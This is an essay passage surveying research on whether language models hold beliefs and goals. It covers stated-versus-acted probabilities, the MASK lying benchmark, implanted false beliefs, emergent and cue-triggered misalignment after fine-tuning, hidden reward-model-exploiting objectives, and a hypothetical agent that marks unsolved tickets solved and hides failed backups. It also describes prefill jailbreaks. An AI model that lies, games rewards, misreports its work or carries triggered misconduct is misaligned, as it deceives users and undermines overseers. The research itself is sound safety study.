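A model's stated probability can guide its decisions yet omit some of the information those decisions depend on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this without assuming anything about the model's goals.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. When asked in separate conversations what it would do, it diagnoses the disease in 100 of the patients. Of those 100, 40 turn out to have it, compared with 20 of the other 100. The stated probability was accurate, since 60 of the 200 patients were ill. But the patients it diagnosed were twice as likely to be ill as the rest, so its decisions must have drawn on information that the stated probability left out. If a stated belief is complete, then among patients given the same probability, the model's decisions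 should not help predict who is ill.

Yamin and colleagues applied this test to four models on four diagnostic tasks, and all 16 combinations failed it. The size of the failure varied by model and by illness. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, but by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. By illness, the average reduction ranged from 2 per cent for children with a fever to 16 per cent for heart disease. With four tasks these averages are rough, but they suggest that a stated probability can capture nearly all of a model's belief about one illness but only part of its belief about another.

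Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. Passing both tests would show only that some roughly rational decision-maker with the stated belief could have behaved the same way, not that the model holds that belief. The researchers point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

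It also matters whether a model is asked for the chance that a patient is ill or for its confidence in an answer it has already given. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The reported confidence tracked that decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right. Such a report could help people predict what a model will do but mislead them about how far to trust that model.

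### Changing a belief when evidence arrives

A model's belief should also change correctly when it receives new evidence. The standard rule, Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the odds of a claim by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. The model put the patient's chance of kidney disease at 0.15, which is odds of 0.176. If it also estimates that a positive test result is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, a positive result should raise the odds to 0.706, or a probability of 0.41. If the model gives 0.6 instead, its answer contradicts its earlier estimates.

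Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule. Some ways of taking in the evidence produced nearly perfect updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Yet the rules of thumb often did better on the task itself. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that some of what the models state about the world is wrong. In the example, if the test result were really eight times likelier in people with the disease, an answer of 0.6 would be close to the truth and the "four times" figure would be wrong.

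Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily state probabilities that fitted one another. This is a problem for the view that all of a model's probabilities come from one consistent set of beliefs. It is less of a problem for the claim that a particular belief guides a particular decision, because someone can act consistently on a belief that they formed badly. More capable models seem to update more coherently, at least among those that have only been through pretraining, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*. But in *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) found that larger models were better at working out what lay behind a stream of evidence, but not reliably better at the predictions that depended on it.

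### No belief, so no lie

MASK, the test of lying, has to establish for each of its 1,500 examples whether a model believed the opposite of what it said. Patterns over hundreds of cases can't settle that. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get someone to accept it. To find the belief, they ask the model about the fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two questions about related details. They then compare the belief with what the model says when a prompt gives it a reason to lie.

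If the model's unpressured answers conflict, the test records "no belief" for that fact and doesn't count the pressured answer as a lie. The method is content-relative, so it can attribute to a model a belief about the US poverty rate but not about the next item on the list, without settling whether the model is a believer in general. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often and had more accurate beliefs, but they were no more honest.

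The main honesty score is the share of all examples on which the model didn't lie. A model isn't counted as lying about a fact if it has no belief about it, so missing beliefs can raise its score. Suppose one model has beliefs about 900 of 1,000 facts and lies about 300 of them, while another has beliefs about 500 and lies about 250. The second scores higher, 75 per cent against 70, although it lies about half of what it believes and the first lies about a third. Ren and colleagues record missing beliefs separately and leave those examples out of some analyses. Comparisons between models should also account for missing beliefs in these ways.

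A more serious difficulty is that MASK finds out what a model believes in a calm conversation and assumes that the model still believes it under pressure. Tern would say five times that Orders is live, and then, while running commands, write "test copy" in the log for the staff to read. MASK's rule would count that as a lie, but the engineers' table suggests that Tern doesn't use the right information when it runs commands.

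Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that real models are different. After each answer GPT-4o gave under pressure, they asked a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, in effect whether the answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the test's verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time, which shows that the model had the information moments later. But removing the pressure also changes the setting back, and Tern too might correct its log if someone asked about it. Finding the true fact in the reasoning that led to the false statement would be better evidence of a lie.

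One of the six kinds of prompt in MASK skips the questions about belief. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these prompts give the model the relevant facts privately while encouraging it to tell the user something else, so the test treats those facts as the model's beliefs. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the model in the maze could report a wall correctly and still walk into it, which is a reason to check.

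A test could also ask many more than two questions about related facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates how likely it is that a model has a structured belief by checking whether it consistently gets both a fact and related facts right. For Tern and Canberra, the related facts might include where the Australian parliament meets and which city lies between Sydney and Melbourne.

### Beliefs that researchers put there

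Nobody knows exactly how a model acquired most of its beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by implanting false beliefs and measuring their depth, meaning whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim in the same way as knowledge it already had.

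One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model would use this claim by asking it for code for a smart oven, about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

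They compared three ways of implanting 24 such claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Editing the network directly, with a newer method related to the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, mostly failed. Putting a persuasive description in the prompt made the model use the claim in its work, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true, worked best. The trained model often defended the claim in the debate and cited supporting details from the documents. In a test on another model, Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, the model mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

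How well this worked depended on the claim. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- false but conceivable events from before then, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
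- blatant errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

The training usually produced lasting beliefs in the first three groups and was much less reliable in the fourth. Because the model and training method were the same throughout, this is unusually clear evidence that how deeply a model holds a belief depends on the belief's content. The researchers attribute the difference to blatant errors contradicting basic knowledge, which fits the idea that beliefs need support from other beliefs. A model can accept a change to Indonesia's diplomacy without revising much else, but a change to the law of gravity would also affect what it believes about orbits, tides and much of the rest of physics.

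The activations gave similar results. Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But the researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge, and these detected most of the false claims. They missed all of the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

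Some implanted beliefs also worked in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers gave it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong. A researcher who used only one of these tests would conclude that the implant had succeeded or failed depending on which one they chose.

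## Whether goals stay in the domain where they were learned

The model trained on a false law of gravity relied on that law in one setting and corrected it in another. A goal that a model learns in training could also be limited to some settings, or it could appear in settings unrelated to the training. Suppose Tern's developers reward it for closing support tickets quickly, and it learns to mark unsolved problems as solved. If Tern has only learned a bad habit with tickets, the developers can fix the ticket system. If it has acquired the goal of looking successful, it may also hide failed backups. People worry most about this kind of goal in powerful AI.

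### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a stated goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The calculation has four steps:

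1. State the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does, scoring each by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the system's actions.
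4. Subtract the score that pure guessing would get.

As a formula,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, E_π is the average over what the system does, and the sum covers all its decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at a decision, |D| is the number of possible actions, and the maximum is over the policies π_maxent from the second step.

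In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same. That policy scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, while guessing at random scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG for getting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

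A MEG score is always relative to a stated goal, such as getting cheese in the mouse's case. Observers who don't know the goal can search a family of utility functions, but they have to choose the family. If they leave out the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. If they include the system's own actions among the outcomes, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

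The score also depends on the range of situations it covers. A second mouse might always run to the cheese in a lit maze and always run away from it in a dark one, spending half its time in each. Its MEG for cheese over both mazes would be 0, the same as for a mouse that chooses at random. Measured in each maze separately, it would be 0.69, because MEG gives reliable avoidance the same score as reliable pursuit. A single score for both mazes would hide the fact that the mouse behaves predictably in each. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores can change with circumstances, and suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that continue to predict its behaviour.

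### How hard a model tries

A low score can also come from lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated skill from effort by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

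In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers also had it measure a block as a separate task. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, a model with this measuring ability could reach 18 cm, and the model actually builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices.

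Most of the eight models tested scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the task. This gives some support to a general claim about how hard a model works at goals it is given, but not to claims about what other goals it has. The evidence is also limited because all the tasks involved stacking blocks and the models date from early 2025 or before. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system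 with a misaligned objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it, which is another reason not to infer a model's own goals from good performance.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

The best-known evidence that training in one domain can change conduct in others comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

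How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from the same requests with secure code in the replies. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for that code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in their tests. The second control is more informative because only the apparent purpose of the code changed. Giving someone insecure code suggests ill will if they trust you to write secure code, but not if they asked for it to teach a class.

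OpenAI researchers soon produced the effect without any code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. But a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned.

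Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much the extent to which misconduct spreads to other fields varies between models. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. They report each increase, or shift, as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a model that deceived in 50 per cent of its answers before training and 70 per cent afterwards rose by 20 points out of a possible 50, a shift of 0.4. The table gives average shifts for five of the models.

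| Model | All eight kinds of misconduct | Deception alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, at the bottom, changed least. This is encouraging, but Gemma-4 still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8 barely changed, possibly because the training method couldn't alter some of the parts that move information between tokens in its unusual design. Ministral changed most, but it also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its shift.

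The label "misaligned" covered very different changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code, the original training material, scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions, yet the training raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misconduct. Knowing that a model has become misaligned therefore doesn't tell a developer whether to expect lies, insults or bad medical advice.

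These experiments show that misconduct spreads across domains, but they don't show that a goal does. A model with the goal of harming people should act to harm them in most situations where it can, and a model that gives harmful answers to one in five selected questions doesn't do that. One-off answers also can't show whether a model would look for another way to do harm if its first attempt failed. A stronger test would give the model trained on insecure code a long task with several ways to cause the same harm, then block the first one it tries.

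### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The training data in these experiments rewarded only bad code or bad advice, so a model could have learned only that. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that general misbehavior is easier to learn. They got a model to misbehave in one field alone by adding a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere, but the broad change fitted the training data better than the narrow one and held up better when they disturbed it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the training schedule. They found no strong run that both fitted the training data as well as usual and left the model better behaved on other questions.

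The broad lesson may be easier to learn because a language model has already learned in pretraining to write as many kinds of character, including malicious ones. A little training on bad advice may simply make one of those characters more active. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a full written reply, but it still produced broad misalignment. Some of the models' written reasoning included references to playing a "bad boy" character. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a feature (a direction in the activations, much like a persona vector) that they labelled "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

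In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in four open models by strengthening single features of this kind. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the character already exists in a model before it is trained on bad data. Nadaf ran identical replies through an ordinary Qwen model with 14 billion weights twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four fields, and these sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per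 cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad data, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that broad misalignment in that model depends on something it already had, but weaker evidence about why the model generalises from narrow training, because removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast between the two kinds of insecure code. Models trained on the plain version gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the version with an educational purpose.

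Researchers also disagree about how deep the change goes. Wang and colleagues reversed it with a few hundred harmless examples, which might suggest that the model had only changed its manner. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a model recovered even faster, after 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. The model may have been responding partly to length, so a quick recovery is poor evidence about what happened to its goals.

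### One goal behind many habits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model whose goal they knew, whereas researchers in most of these studies had to guess what the model had learned. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as human raters would. The researchers trained a language model on documents that described errors in such reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the errors. The model went on to exploit others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

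Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what its objective was. Three of them found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining features inside the model.

As with the office agent that kept its access, one goal explains habits that look unrelated when an auditor checks each field separately. The model's goal here is to do whatever it thinks reward models like. That goal is broad, but what it leads to in each field depends on a narrow belief about reward models, so someone who knew the goal but had never seen the documents couldn't have predicted the chocolate.

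### Misconduct that needs a cue

A model can also look harmless on every ordinary test and misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues produced this behaviour with methods that developers might use to prevent misalignment, such as mixing bad training data with good. In one experiment, they trained a model on 80 per cent ordinary recipes and 20 per cent fish recipes containing poison. They then asked it the usual questions with and without a mention of the sea.

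| Model and training data | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | The user is bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same instruction | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | The user is preparing materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

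The last row qualifies the original experiment, in which training on insecure code with an educational purpose had seemed harmless. In GPT-4.1, the misconduct appeared when the question had an educational purpose too. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. Retraining reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct, it still gave misaligned answers about 0.4 per cent of the time with the Python instruction, roughly ten times the rate without that instruction.

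In all these cases, the misconduct needed a cue from the training data, but it then went well beyond anything in that data. A model trained on flawed code and harmless chat gave misaligned answers to general questions, but rarely unless it had to write them as Python. It would be roughly accurate to say that this model's bad goals appear when it writes in the form of code, but not that they are confined to programming, since the subject of the question hardly mattered.

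The boundary doesn't always follow the meaning of the cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many ordinary ones. Every example carried the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers hoped the instruction would account for the odd answers, so that the model wouldn't take on the character in general. The trained models seldom gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses most of the same words. Someone predicting where the character would appear would probably not have included that case. Results also varied a great deal between training runs.

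### Good conduct with a limited range

Safety training may have similar limits. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that current methods reinforce shallow dispositions and don't give models the ability to deliberate when norms conflict. Developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and an attacker can word a harmful request so that the model puts helpfulness first. Tern might refuse to write a fake email from a bank but agree when the user says it will be used to train staff to spot fraud. A careful person might agree to that too, but would want to know who would receive the email.

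Rao and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues (2024) that safety training is shallow in a more literal sense, mainly affecting the first few tokens of a reply. If an attacker supplies the opening words, such as "Sure, here is how", the model may continue from there instead of refusing.

Successful attacks don't prove that a model lacks the goal of avoiding harm, because con artists also fool people with firm values. A better test would word the same conflict in many ways and check whether the model notices it and resolves it the same way each time. If the model does so only for wordings that its safety training covered, the goal extends no further than that training.

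### Choices that fit one scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim that models have goals of their own across all subjects. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked each model which it would prefer. Then they tested whether each model's choices fit a single scale of value.

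Their method, a Thurstonian model, gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is again the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. If a model's choices contradict one another, no set of averages will predict them well.

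The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The preferences also carried over to some open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

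Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the first part on seven recent models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back. They then tested whether these apparent preferences affected how well the models worked. Each model wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see this promise compared the results.

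Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because an appeal to make a serious effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They also didn't ignore the promised outcome, since work done for a clearly harmful cause was worse than work done for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman also found that high-ranked outcomes didn't lead to better work than offering nothing. This comparison matters because many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, so a model that cared about any lives at all might have tried equally hard for both.

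The preferences seem to reach some other settings. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work that found only moderate coherence between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal.

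### The same choice in a news article and a video

Early studies gave models questionnaires designed for people, on politics, morality and personality. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that the results shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers. Forced choices were meant to solve this problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured remained stable when they translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them or added unrelated text.

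Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. One experiment compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. In 37 per cent of 300 comparisons between two tasks, the model's choices differed significantly. All five models favoured richer countries more with no task and poorer countries more in the video script. Changing the task affected the choices much more than paraphrasing did.

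A second experiment used 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues. The categories stayed in much the same order from task to task, but the order within some categories changed, and exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model traded ten lives in one country for one in another when it had no task, a change of that size would make the rate about four to one or 25 to one. Models are also inconsistent about exact amounts when they estimate someone else's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce the amounts that models said a person would pay.

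Someone who thinks models have stable values could reply that a model writing a video script chooses what suits the script, as a speechwriter would, and that its own preferences appear only when it has no task. This is possible, but it needs evidence that choices made without a task are a better guide to the model's preferences, for example because they predict what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence against their predicting what it does in written work.

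Trhlik and colleagues also found that the most capable of their five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the task, and that the smallest was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if there is one, it needn't conflict with the finding that coherence grows with scale, because a more capable model could be both more consistent within each setting and better at telling settings apart. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities would then be a good guide to how a model chooses between described outcomes, but not to what it will work for.

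### What broad and narrow tests miss

Suppose two auditors examine each of these models. One checks for bad goals by asking the model a wide mix of ordinary questions. The other checks only the field the model was trained in.

The second auditor would report a programming fault in the GPT-4o trained on insecure code but miss its praise for Nazis, which the first auditor would find. The second would also notice the chocolate in the recipes from Marks and colleagues' model without suspecting a goal that extended to other fields. The first auditor would see no misaligned answers from the model trained on poisoned fish recipes and approve it, while the second would find the poison. Neither would think to ask it about a fishing trip. The first auditor would also wrongly expect the models that ranked outcomes consistently to work harder for the outcomes they ranked highest.

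The first auditor's test is less general than it looks, because eight questions in a chat window, or 500 outcomes in a forced choice, still come from particular settings. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the models that misbehave only when they write Python strings. Repeating the same broad questions in the style of each kind of material the developers used in training would help more.

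Tern's developers could do this for the model's goal of looking successful. They would give Tern failed backups, missed deadlines and wrong forecasts to report, first in plain conversation and then in support-ticket format. If Tern hides the failures in both, the goal has spread beyond tickets, and fixing the ticket system won't be enough. If it hides them only in tickets, the developers should keep that format out of its other work while they retrain it, and then test the retrained model in both formats.

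## How narrow an attribution can be before it explains nothing

Suppose the tests show that Tern hides failures in support tickets but admits them in conversation. The developers conclude that Tern has the goal of looking successful when it handles support tickets. Tern then fails to fix a broken printer and says so in the ticket. The developers could accept that their claim failed in this case, or they could say that the goal covers every ticket except those about printers. If Tern hides a printer fault the following Friday, they could add that the goal does cover printer tickets on Fridays.

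An observer who may draw a new domain after every surprise can fit an attribution to any record of behaviour, so the attribution predicts nothing about what Tern will do. This is a serious objection to content-relative attributions, because the freedom to choose a domain is what they add to global ones.

If attributions were made as narrow as possible, an observer would describe Tern as a lookup table. Smith and colleagues discuss such a model, which only stores a reply for each of a great many inputs. People might judge some of its replies deceptive, but a classifier that read the model's internals couldn't use those replies to find the other lies, because nothing in the table connects one entry with another.

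Broad attributions can also explain nothing, which is why Smolin and Wilder kept the equations in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* simple. Whether an attribution explains anything depends on how much freedom the observer had in fitting the description to the answers, not just on how many domains it covers.

### Three descriptions of the same answers

An invented example shows how to limit that freedom. Tern answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether leftovers are still safe to eat, 25 in each of four settings: chatting with home cooks, advising restaurants, planning hospital meals, and clearing out an office fridge as an agent. Three observers describe the answers.

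One observer says that Tern believes leftovers keep for four days, which matches 70 of Tern's 100 answers. A second attributes a different belief in each setting, and matches 92: four days for home cooks, two for restaurants, one for the hospital and six for the office fridge. The last observer matches all 100 by attributing a separate belief for every answer, such as that Monday's lentil soup is safe when a home cook asks about it on Wednesday.

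We can answer the objection by having the observers predict answers they haven't seen. Suppose Tern gets 100 new questions about other dishes in the same settings. The observer with one belief might get 69 right and the observer with four might get 90. The observer with 100 beliefs has none about the new dishes, so would have to guess and would get about 50 right. Smolin and Wilder's predictions for unseen domains were a harder test of the same kind.

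Any content-relative attribution requires fixing the domains before seeing the answers, which guards against patterns that arise by chance. Suppose a model answers by tossing a coin. The chance that it says yes to at least 16 of 20 questions in a domain chosen beforehand is about 0.6 per cent. But an observer who searches 500 separate domains of 20 questions has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with 16 or more yes answers. The observer could then attribute to the model a belief it doesn't have, and report a reliability of at least 0.8.

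### Putting a price on each attribution

Sometimes no new answers are available, for example because an incident happened only once. The observers can then count every attribution they add toward the total length of their description, and prefer the shortest description. Statisticians call this approach minimum description length. It measures length in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

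With *k* attributions at *c* bits each, *n* answers and a share *e* of errors, the total is

*kc* + *n*H(*e*), where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

H(*e*) is the average number of bits per answer needed to record whether the prediction was right. It is 0.88 when 70 per cent of predictions are right and 0.40 when 92 per cent are right. The second figure is lower because errors are rarer, so a short code can cover a long run of correct predictions. The table gives the totals for Tern's first 100 answers, counting 10 bits for each attribution.

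| Description | Right | Bits for attributions | Bits for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief for all settings | 70% | 10 | 88 | 98 |
| One belief per setting | 92% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| One belief per answer | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Listing the 100 answers without attributing anything to Tern would take 100 bits. The single belief takes only two bits fewer than that list, and the four beliefs take 20 fewer. The 100 separate beliefs take ten times as many bits as the answers they are meant to explain.

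The 10-bit penalty is only partly arbitrary. Ten yes-or-no choices can pick one item out of 1,024, so the penalty is fair for an observer who started with about that many candidate attributions. An observer who considered a million candidates, including "tickets about printers, except on Fridays", should set it at 20 bits. The same reasoning rules out the attribution to the coin-tossing model. A domain of 20 answers in which the attribution fits 80 per cent of the time saves about 6 bits, but picking that domain out of 500 takes 9.

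Changing the price changes which description is shortest.

| Bits per attribution | One belief | Four beliefs | 100 beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88 | 41 | 30 |
| 1 | 89 | 44 | 100 |
| 10 | 98 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 108 | 120 | 2,000 |

Of these three descriptions, the 100 beliefs are shortest when each attribution takes less than about 0.4 bits, the four beliefs are shortest from there up to about 16 bits, and the single belief is shortest above that. But attributing an arbitrary yes or no takes at least one bit, and at one bit each the 100 beliefs are just the list of answers. At 20 bits, the single belief is shorter than the other two descriptions but longer than the plain list, so none of the three is worth using. If the single belief had been right 80 per cent of the time, its total at 20 bits would have been 92, and it would have been the best choice.

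How narrow the domains should be also depends on how much evidence there is. Suppose the second observer splits each setting into hot and cold dishes, which takes eight beliefs and raises the accuracy to 96 per cent. For 100 answers at 10 bits per attribution, the total rises from 80 to 104 bits, so the split isn't worth making. For 1,000 answers with the same accuracy, the total falls from 442 to 322 bits. So an observer can be right to reject a narrow domain after a short test and accept it after a long one.

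This method's results depend on which domains have short names, and the calculation can't correct for that. Someone who coins a single word for "printer tickets on Fridays" can make that domain look as simple as "geography". The observers therefore have to agree on their vocabulary beforehand, and people can reasonably disagree about which domains deserve a short name. The familiar names may not be the best ones for language models, whose categories may differ from people's. A test on new answers is a useful check, because shortening a domain's name doesn't improve anyone's predictions.

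### The same answers with a different goal

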